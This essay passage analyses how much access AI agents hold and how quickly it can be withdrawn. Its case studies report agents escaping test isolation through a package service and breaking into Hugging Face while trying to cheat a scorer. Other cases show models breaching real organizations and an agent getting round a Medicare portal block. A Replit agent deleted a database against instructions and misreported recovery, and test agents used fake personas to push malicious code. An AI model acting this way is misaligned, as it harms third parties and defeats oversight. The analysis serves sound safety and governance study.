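Software development is a good test of what determines permissions in practice, since so much agent activity happens there. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant asked to summarize the open issues in one GitHub project. It needs two read-only tools. If the user connects it with a common type of access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can access. A narrower token would be enough for the summary, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix some code, which needs write access, and then to work on another project. The broad token saves the user from stopping to grant more access each time.

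The amount of access in this example depends on the type of token and on how GitHub's connector for AI agents presents its tools, not on what a summary is worth. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), a paper on the standard behind such connectors, had earlier counted more than 90 tools in GitHub's connector, including tools for deleting files and activity logs. Most programs that run agents gave users no easy way to choose a safe subset, and almost all accepted new tools automatically. If a connector's maker added a tool for deleting whole projects, agents already using that connector would gain it without anyone at the firm deciding to allow it.

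People gave software too much access long before AI agents existed. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub in which 99.8 percent had more privileges than they needed. Most of those workflows probably followed fixed instructions, which made the excess less dangerous. Agents may even favor the more powerful tool. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a study of 544 scenarios in which six of eleven agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30 percent of cases where a less privileged one would have been enough.

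Asking users to approve each action is supposed to limit how agents use this access. Claude Code originally asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve, and that some turn off every prompt instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The test results in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) are more worrying. People mostly wrote rules telling the agent to ask them first, and users had approved most of the overreach that agents carried out.

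Narayanan and Kapoor write that when a person must approve every action, the person usually ends up approving without really checking, or the product loses out to a less safe one. This criticism is sensible, but it makes it less reassuring that a person is apparently involved in 73 percent of calls.

*Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that automatic approval became the default for many users starting on August 14, 2026. The new mode reduces routine prompts but keeps security checks. Anthropic says it matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested, and users can choose another default. The new mode may well be safer than manual approval by a tired person. But in February, automatic approval was a setting that users chose more often as they gained experience. Now a new user can start with a version of it on the first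 day, whether the project is a hobby website or a bank's payment system. This is another reason the February figures are out of date.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and needn't follow from greater capability. Claude Code's new default is an example, but Anthropic made that decision for a very large number of users at once. Most of them never had to consider what the agent was worth to them or what it could damage.

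### Hospitals and offices

Low economic value most reliably indicates shallow integration in regulated and safety-critical work. A regulator can demand evidence before a hospital uses a diagnostic tool, and investigators can often trace a crash to the car that caused it. In the model above, these pressures raise a firm's expected loss, so it either restricts the AI or leaves it out. Even in this work, caution often causes the low value rather than the reverse. The AI insurance agent in the study by Pan and colleagues follows a fixed sequence of steps, even though teams reported that similar agents finish tasks about ten times as fast as people.

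The inference is much weaker for software and office systems. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that market pressure improved safety in transport because people could link an accident to a product, but failed with social media because nobody could agree on which harms the recommendation algorithms had caused. Harm from office agents can be similarly hard to trace. In 1Password's survey, 71 percent of respondents said their company didn't fully know which agents were using credentials. A company that can't tell which agent leaked a file will struggle to work out which permission to remove.

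Offices also often adopt AI without the tests that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 52 percent of employees admitted using AI tools without approval, often through personal accounts. Okta sells identity management, so, like 1Password, it has an interest in reporting such problems. But employees have little reason to admit to this falsely, and the result shows that they can bring AI tools into a company that hasn't tested them. Such a tool may save one person only twenty minutes a week and still be able to read that person's entire mailbox.

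The same organization often uses both regulated and ordinary systems. A hospital may spend two years testing an AI that reads X-rays and recommends a diagnosis to a doctor. Its IT department may connect an agent to the file storage in an afternoon, even though that agent might be able to delete the X-rays.

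## How quickly can an AI system's access be withdrawn?

The hospital would lose little by disconnecting its file-storage agent, but somebody first has to discover that something is wrong, and damage may remain afterward. People reassured by AI's small economic role would expect the IT department to disconnect the agent as quickly as it connected it, which took an afternoon.

### Four intervals

Revocation is the withdrawal of a system's access, from the decision to the moment it can no longer act. Harm can begin before the decision and last long after the cutoff, so there are four intervals to time:

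- Noticing lasts from the first harmful action until somebody realizes that something is wrong. It depends on how visible the harm is and how often people check the agent's work.
- Deciding lasts until someone with the authority to do so orders the agent's removal. It depends on how strong the evidence is and what the organization would lose without the agent.
- Cutting off access lasts until the agent can no longer act. It depends on how many credentials the agent holds and what else uses them.
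- Restoring lasts until the organization has repaired the damage. It depends on backups, and some damage is permanent.

An agent's value mainly affects the second interval. In the hypothetical firm, one agent saves $2 million a year and the other $40,000, so switching them off for a day while someone investigates costs about $5,500 and $110 respectively. If staff suspect that an agent might do $1 million of damage that day, switching off the first is worthwhile once the chance exceeds about 1 in 180, and switching off the second once it exceeds about 1 in 9,000. The lower threshold is an advantage of low-value uses, as long as nothing else depends on the agent.

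People can also take longer to notice a problem with a low-value agent. Suppose the storage cleaner starts deleting backups at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and nobody looks at it until 9 a.m. on Monday. A more valuable agent does the same at the same time, but staff check its work every few hours, even on weekends. Their managers then argue for two days about whether they can do without it.

| Interval | Storage cleaner | Valuable agent |
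|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 55 hours | 4 hours |
| Deciding | 10 minutes | 48 hours |
| Cutting off access | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Total time able to act | 58 hours | 55 hours |

With these invented numbers, the storage cleaner stays active slightly longer, even though the engineer needs only ten minutes to decide. Restoring the backups would take the same amount of time in both cases.

Many organizations are poorly equipped to notice when an agent's access should be withdrawn. In 2026 the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed more than 500 security professionals around the world and found that no single safeguard for agents, such as human approval or an audit trail, was used by more than 40 percent of organizations, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*. Without an audit trail, staff may see that files are missing but have no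 record of which agent deleted them.

### Expiring tokens and long-lived keys

An access token with an expiry date ends access without anyone having to notice a problem or make a decision. Canceling a token early may not end access immediately. Services that check with the issuer at every request reject a canceled token right away, but those that check only the token's signature and expiry date accept it until it expires. At those services, a one-hour token canceled at a random moment works for another 30 minutes on average. Many applications also hold a longer-lived token that they exchange for new access tokens, and the company has to cancel that as well.

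Other programs use keys that never expire. Companies limit how long a stolen key works by rotating keys, which means issuing a new key, giving it to every program that needs it, and disabling the old one. If a company rotates a key every 90 days, a thief who copies it at a random time can use it for 45 days on average. With yearly rotation, the average is about six months. Rotation doesn't end the agent's access, because the company gives it the new key too.

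Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports that 92 percent of organizations in the SANS survey don't rotate all their keys every 90 days. NHIs, or "non-human identities," are the accounts and keys that software uses. A common reason for not rotating keys is fear of breaking service accounts, which programs use to log in to other programs. The 92 percent can include organizations that rotate only some keys on time, or all of them more slowly. Fifty-nine percent rotated fewer than half of their keys each quarter, and 15 percent didn't know their rate. If the 92 percent includes both groups, the remaining 18 percent or so rotate at least half of their keys on time, but not all.

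The survey covers all kinds of machine credentials, and many of them probably belong to ordinary programs. It also doesn't measure how long a stolen key keeps working. A company that never rotates its keys might still disable one within minutes of learning it had leaked.

Staff may reasonably fear that withdrawing an AI agent's access will break other systems. Suppose an agent that cleans up storage shares a key with the payroll program and an old script that nobody remembers writing. The company can easily decide to drop the agent, but disabling its key would also stop payroll, so staff have to give payroll a new key first. They will learn about the script only when it fails. A low-value agent can therefore take as long to cut off as a valuable one, because the company depends on the key it uses. Giving every agent its own key avoids this problem.

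Similar worries lead companies to leave access on all the time. Help Net Security's *The hidden risk of non-human identities in AI adoption* describes a survey by Delinea, which sells access-management software. Seventy-four percent of organizations said they needed standing access for software accounts and AI agents to keep services running, and 59 percent said they had no workable alternative. One alternative is just-in-time access, which a system grants for a task and removes afterward. Only 16 percent used it, while 34 percent used long-lived credentials.

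Delinea benefits if companies worry about standing access, and its respondents may not be good judges of their own security. Eighty-seven percent said their identity security was ready for AI, but 46 percent said their governance of AI identities was deficient, so at least 33 percent said both. The survey is better evidence that companies feel pressure to keep standing access than that they have to.

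### Actions already under way

Disabling a credential may not stop actions the agent has already started. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that gets approval for an order and places it in a queue. If the firm lowers the agent's trading limit before the order goes out, the program that processes the queue may still send it because it treats anything in the queue as approved.

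Shajari's solution is to number each version of the agent's authority. If an order carries the number 41 and the firm then lowers the agent's limit, the current number becomes 42. A checkpoint just before the broker compares the two numbers and rejects the order. This worked with a simulated broker, but Shajari tested only trading software. The method also needs a checkpoint wherever an action takes effect, which an ordinary company's file storage or email may not have.

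The storage cleaner could cause the same problem with a single setting. Many cloud services let an administrator create a rule that deletes files after a certain age. If the agent set that age to one day, the cloud service would keep deleting files even after the company had removed the agent and closed all its accounts. Whoever removes an agent therefore needs to review the settings it changed as well as its credentials.

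A company can also withdraw only part of an agent's authority. Shajari suggests that in a market crisis, a firm might lower a trading agent's limits, require human approval for each trade, or restrict it to making recommendations. Having these options could speed up the decision about a valuable agent. For example, a manager who would spend two days debating whether to stop all trading might agree in five minutes to require approval for large orders.

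### Switching off a model at its provider

An AI company can stop many agents at once by switching off the model they run on, without having to find the agents or know which passwords they hold. OpenAI routinely switches off old models. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI gave customers six months' notice that these models would stop accepting requests through its standard interface. From December 11, programs that request them are due to get an error, and customers' fine-tuned versions are due to stop too. The notice period is for customers' benefit, so OpenAI could presumably act much faster in an emergency.

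This is the best evidence for the reassuring view, but switching off a model doesn't cancel its agents' credentials. TecAdmin notes that most code needs only a new model name to work with a replacement. A developer who changes that name gives the new model all the access the old one had. This is convenient when the old model is just out of date. But if the provider withdrew it because it had acquired an unintended goal in training, a similarly trained replacement might have the same goal, and it would have the same credentials.

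A withdrawal can also be temporary, as with the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which lasted about 18 days. A customer who had built a product around the model could lose most of a month's work in that time, though one who could switch to another model might hardly notice.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model built for tasks with many steps. By September 25, it had announced a broader pause, which covered tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that the broader pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

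A company that controls both the models and the computers they run on can therefore order a broad pause within days of an incident and end it whenever it chooses. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that the company itself judges. By December, it was selling newer models such as GPT-6.2 Sol, but this doesn't show when the pause ended or whether it still applied to some internal models.

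A developer has less control over a model that runs on someone else's computers. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a working copy, and the developer cannot switch it off.

### A cutoff that never happened

The dispute over the coding tool Cursor shows that a provider with the power to cut off access may delay using it. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It proposed November 12 as the cutoff date, giving 76 days' notice, the longest its contract allowed, so that developers could keep access for as long as possible. It refused to supply future models in the meantime.

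The cutoff would probably have caused little disruption. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) cites Cursor co-founder Michael Truell, who put OpenAI's share of the tool's model traffic at about 5 percent. He had an interest in making the loss look small, but users could also choose models from Anthropic and others. Some could have kept using OpenAI's models by entering their own key, though only for chat and agents they ran directly, not for autocomplete, automations or background agents.

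On November 12, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the companies announced a new agreement on December 2. By then SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build, and it offered all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including the most powerful, Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Ninety-six days after the notice, Cursor's users still had access to OpenAI's models, including newer ones.

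This was a commercial dispute, and nobody claimed that the models in Cursor were misbehaving. OpenAI might have acted within hours if they had been. Still, OpenAI took far longer to decide than one would expect from the 5 percent figure. It had to consider individual developers who relied on its models, and it could get something from SpaceX in return for continued access.

The workaround with personal keys also matters for safety. If a provider cuts off a tool because it distrusts the tool's owner, developers can bring the same model back into the tool by connecting their own keys. A full withdrawal would have to cover those keys too.

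### The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude

The US Defense Department stopped using Claude for most purposes, but it missed its own deadline. On February 27, 2026, the day before the US and Israel attacked Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to phase out Anthropic's products. He gave the order after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, says an official confirmed on October 5 that the department had stopped. That was 220 days after the order and more than a month after the deadline.

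Removing Claude was hard because it was part of the Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organizing intelligence. Officials used Maven to gather satellite images and drone footage, and used Claude and other models to help identify possible targets. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools "are not just plug and play."

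Accounts differ on how long Claude stayed in use there. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters on September 10 that the move was about 90 percent complete and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in its operations against Iran in the week before October 5, and sources described it as embedded in Maven. Michael had an interest in presenting the move as a success, and several of the BBC's sources were anonymous. In both accounts, though, the department was still using Claude after the August deadline.

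Even the October halt may have been only partial. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* quotes a spokesperson who said the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products." But in November, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his answer, which ruled out only war activities, supply chain activities and the uses Anthropic had refused.

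Claude had not returned to the excluded work by then. In August, a California judge had ruled against one of the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, but a federal appeals court had upheld the other on September 25. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending on November 18.

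Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that government contractors outside the department who rely on Anthropic's models could also break their contracts or have to interrupt their services. The law firm notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, its model for government use, after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. If Anthropic couldn't alter a deployed copy, it may not have been able to switch one off remotely either. In that case, only the department could stop using the model, and it needed seven months to do so.

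Michael thought the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, whichever company made it. The department has since signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI, which should make the next replacement easier. But several suppliers help only if staff can move the work between them, and a model that nobody has connected to Maven would still take time to install.

### Planned withdrawals and emergencies

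The Pentagon's 220 days are a poor estimate of how long an emergency shutdown would take, but better evidence of how long an organization may need to replace a deeply integrated system. The department was looking for replacements during a war, and it objected to Anthropic's restrictions, not to anything like sabotage by Claude. If officials had found Claude falsifying intelligence, they could have blocked it much sooner and accepted the disruption. Replacement time still matters in an emergency because officials who know they have no replacement may demand more proof before they act.

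Low-value uses mostly avoid this problem because they rarely need a replacement. The reassuring view is therefore largely right about the deciding interval for these uses, and providers' ability to switch off models also supports it.

A quick decision to withdraw access helps only if it comes before the damage is done. At 100 megabytes a second, an agent could copy 100 gigabytes of customer records to an outside server in about 17 minutes. If staff notice after an hour, deciding in ten minutes protects those records no better than deciding in two days. Only limits set in advance could have protected them, such as a block on large transfers or a rule that keeps the agent from reading the records.

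A company can measure how long it takes to cut off an agent's access, and see what else breaks, by disabling one on a quiet day. The storage cleaner is a good candidate because its owner can easily spare it. If payroll also stops, the company has learned that the two share a key while it still has time to replace it.

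## What have actual failures shown about output, access and damage?

Disabling an agent on a quiet day shows what depends on its access, but not how much harm that access could do. The best evidence on harm comes from real failures, and the table below compares seven. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The same year, somebody hid a backdoor (a secret way in) in XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files. The other five cases involve AI agents, and in four of them people were testing the agents rather than using them for ordinary work.

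| Case | Economic output | Access granted | Access taken beyond the grant | Time to detection | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $3.06 billion in yearly revenue | Deep access to customers' Windows machines | None | 78 minutes until withdrawal | 8.5 million machines crashed; large US firms lost an estimated $5.4 billion |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | No sales | A contributor's right to publish new versions | A hidden way into servers | About five weeks | None known |
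| Replit agent, 2025 | A few hundred dollars in fees from one customer | Power to change a live database | None | Probably within a day | Loss of about 2,400 records, later restored |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | None from the main model | Isolated computers and a service for installing software | Internet access; control of servers at two companies | A few days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI | Theft of credentials, private code and limited internal data |
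| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | None from the tests | Simulated networks, with the internet open by mistake | Systems of three organizations | About three months for the earliest | Theft of credentials; exposure of several hundred rows of data |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | None from the test | Online research | Non-public files | 54 days for OpenAI; the government heard after 84 | Exposure of aggregate statistics and file names |
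| UK government tests, 2026 | None from the tests | Open internet | Accounts under false identities | Up to three days | No real-world harm found |

### Ordinary software with extraordinary reach

CrowdStrike's software watches computers for attacks, so it runs in the most privileged part of Windows. A faulty update on July 19, 2024, crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, 2024). CrowdStrike had nearly 30,000 subscribers (Nadeau, *Recent CrowdStrike outage*), and the disruption reached airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centers. Microsoft's David Weston attributed the broad effects to CrowdStrike's use "by enterprises that run many critical services" (Gately, *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices*, 2024).

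Parametrix estimated that CrowdStrike's update cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion in direct losses. Parametrix insures against cloud outages, so it has some interest in a high estimate. CrowdStrike's revenue in its last full financial year before the outage was $3.06 billion, or about 0.01 percent of US GDP. If the estimate is right, the losses were about 1.8 times that revenue, but still only about 0.02 percent of US GDP, too little to stand out in the growth figures.

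CrowdStrike had earned its access much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to earn theirs. Customers had used it for years and paid well for it. That record was a good reason to think a failure was unlikely on any given day, but it didn't limit the damage a failure could do. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its own review. But many of the crashed machines couldn't stay on long enough to download a fix, so staff had to repair them by hand, and some companies needed days to recover.

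An unpaid volunteer maintained XZ Utils, which had no revenue but is included in many versions of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements for about two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the volunteer to accept more help. Jia Tan eventually got the right to publish new versions, and in February 2024 published one with a backdoor that could have let the attacker run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks later, after noticing that logins on a test machine took half a second too long.

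The compromised version of XZ Utils had mainly reached test editions of Linux, so it did no known damage. If it had spread to ordinary servers, the harm would not have depended on the software's price. Yet Hulten's theorem would put the effect on output of losing XZ Utils at zero, because it had no sales.

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that widely used open-source software would cost $4.15 billion to write once, but $8.8 trillion if every firm that used it had to write its own version. The second figure, a measure of the software's importance to its users, is about 2,100 times the first.

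The $8.8 trillion figure is better evidence of how widely firms depend on software that costs them nothing than of the damage they would suffer if they lost it. If a popular program vanished, most users could keep running their old copies while somebody rewrote it and shared or sold the result. The figure also doesn't measure how much access a program has. A program that draws charts and one that handles logins would be assigned the same value if they cost the same to write and had the same users, but a backdoor in the login program would be far worse.

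### A deletion that needed no break-in

The case most like the storage cleaner happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want. According to his posts at the time, he had told the agent to make no more changes. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also told him the data couldn't be restored, but he got it back.

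The agent used only the access it already had, which let it change the live database. The instruction to stop was given only in conversation, and nothing enforced it. In response, Replit promised to separate live databases from those used in development, which would keep an agent that misunderstands or ignores an instruction during development from reaching live data.

Lemkin could have seen some sign of the danger in a list of the agent's permissions, but not in the few hundred dollars he had paid for its work. However, he was still building the product and recovered quickly, so the case partly supports the view that low-value uses are easy to give up.

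### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, started with much less access. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents worked on isolated virtual computers with no internet access, but they could reach one shared service that OpenAI ran for installing software packages. OpenAI's technical report describes how they turned this service into a message board and then into a route to the internet.

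Once online, the agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had publicly exposed. Between July 11 and 13, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. They ran commands on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and that only a few of its staff used, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, in a version with reduced safeguards.

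OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all of which were supposed to work alone. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, investigated the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Together, the agents on the board sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

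Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that couldn't be solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already worked out the answer they needed by cheating. They kept looking for a way to fool the automated scorer because they expected it to check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, and the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

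The two investigations differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI puts more weight on looking up solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. On either account, the agents were misaligned, but there is little sign that they sought power for its own sake. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things."

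OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behavior emerged more than two months earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On June 27, a security alert led responders to the test, but the staff on call advised that it could continue. On July 4, the agents overloaded the package service until it failed. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8. The people leading the response hadn't realized that the agents were communicating with one another.

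Stopping the tests in June would have cost OpenAI no sales. If low economic value makes AI easy to switch off, this should have been an easy decision. The staff on call didn't understand how serious the activity was. The tests were also still useful to OpenAI, which uses them to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and that may have been a reason to let them continue.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion only on July 20, after an alert about different activity. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In one run, agents built on another model had found key material left by earlier agents and used it to give themselves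 new administrator rights. Revoking the earlier agents' credentials wouldn't have been enough, because the access remained after the agents that first gained it were gone.

The damage was small compared with the access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. Agents also changed one private code repository, but none of the changes reached the live service. The company had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. Because many other companies download models from Hugging Face, an intruder who wanted to cause damage might have harmed far more than one company.

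### Access left open by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 test runs, staff found six in which Claude had broken into a total of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that provided the test environment.

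In the most serious incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an unreleased model broke into a company's web application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

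Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been given false information about where they were. That explanation fits some runs better than others, since Opus 4.7 eventually identified the system as real in all four of its runs and carried on. Anthropic also has an interest in the milder explanation, although it published the evidence against it.

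The earliest of the three incidents dates to April, and Anthropic identified all of them on July 24. It had reached two of the organizations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed an intrusion. An intrusion that does little visible damage can go undetected for months, even when the intruder has the credentials to do more damage.

### Eighty-four days at the Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. On June 18, 2026, the agent used a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way around the block.

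The OpenAI agent that hacked a Medicare web portal saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor." TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that the agent apparently wrote files to an internal server. The contents of those files are not public.

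OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11, after 54 days, and told Services Australia 30 days later, on September 10, through a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts." Services Australia then took five days to notify the country's signals intelligence agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing further delays and worries in Canberra.

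When an agent harms its own user, the person who notices can usually switch it off. In this case, the company that could stop the agent and the agency that needed to check its servers were on different continents, and for a month only one of them knew about the incident. The delay probably did little harm, because the portal was an old system holding data that wasn't very sensitive. A month's delay would matter much more if an agent had taken working passwords.

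### A British test and the XZ backdoor

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

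In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. This resembles the XZ Utils attack, in which Jia Tan spent about two years winning a maintainer's trust. All of the agents' unsanctioned activity, however, took place between July 25 and 28. The agent was less successful than Jia Tan, because the maintainer refused its code. But an agent can try the same thing on many projects at once, and most of them depend on a few volunteers who have little time to check who is writing to them.

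AISI noticed the problem only when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system on July 28. It stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. Its investigation found no real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and the outcome depended "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier."

Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3 percent). These rates are less informative than they look because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it had to exceed its limits to solve the exercise.

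### Granted access and taken access

The agents' behavior in the four test cases would not have shown up in GDP. The agents produced nothing for sale, and although the computers they ran on may have been counted as investment, that would have been true however the agents behaved. These cases are a problem for the view that a small economic footprint limits danger. Defenders of that view can reasonably reply that their argument concerns low-value uses in ordinary organizations, not hacking tests at AI laboratories, but several of the victims were ordinary organizations. Services Australia had given OpenAI's agent only the access that the portal offered to the public. An organization that uses no AI could still have its files read by another organization's agent.

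The test cases also count against judging danger by permissions. A list of permissions for the agents in OpenAI's test would have been something like "run code on an isolated computer, install software packages," which looks harmless next to the storage cleaner's administrator rights. The Medicare agent's list would have been even shorter.

Effective access covers these cases better. With enough care, OpenAI could have noticed that its package service was connected to the internet and that many agents shared one credential for it. Anthropic could have found its open connection by testing it. But some of the routes at OpenAI and Hugging Face went through flaws that nobody had discovered, which no inventory can include.

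What an agent can reach therefore depends partly on its skill. A weaker model on the same isolated computer might have installed its packages, failed its task and stopped. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. When a company upgrades an agent's model, its earlier assessment of the agent's access can become outdated even if no permissions change. These cases show that capability, which Stix and colleagues left out of their framework, can matter a great deal.

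The access people granted still mattered. Every agent in these tests started from a connection that people had provided, on purpose or by mistake. OpenAI cut off its research agents' access to the package service after July 20 and later removed the service from their environment. Hugging Face's users could have made the break-in harder by canceling the credentials they had exposed. An outsider who logs in with a valid credential takes access, but can do so only because somebody granted it to someone else and never withdrew it.

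### How much seven cases can show

These seven cases are well known because they were dramatic or because a company chose to publish them, so they are not a random sample. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on AI agents, cautions that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, made nine days apart, don't establish an industry pattern.

Anthropic found break-ins in about 1 in 23,500 runs, while AISI found out-of-scope actions in about 1 in 12. Much of the difference comes from what they counted. Anthropic searched many kinds of test for successful intrusions, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts and studied a single exercise in which the internet was always open. Neither rate applies to agents in ordinary use, such as those that sort invoices. Nobody has counted how many of those deployments went without incident, so one deleted database could represent a common problem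 or a very rare one.

The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off some safeguards in their hacking tests to find out what the models could do, and the tasks called for breaking into computers. OpenAI says the protections on its released products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked the behavior it found. These claims are plausible, but they come from the companies that sell the products. The Medicare agent's behavior is harder to explain by unusual conditions because its task was to look up statistics.

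Outside investigators had limited means of checking the companies' accounts. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact anything non-public from their report. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. The investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. METR has since called for fuller independent investigations that would trace such behavior to its causes in training. The Decoder reports that METR thinks these could take weeks or months.

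None of the AI incidents came close to a catastrophe. The CrowdStrike case had the largest known financial losses of the seven, and it involved no AI agent and no bad intent. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, still calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot." The agents were trying to get a better test score, and a system with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done more damage.

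Smaller failures in ordinary companies may be missing from the record. Anthropic could search 141,006 runs because it had kept the transcripts, and it searched them only after another company's agents had made the news. Many organizations that use agents have no audit trail to search, so a lack of reported incidents at these organizations is weak evidence that none occurred.

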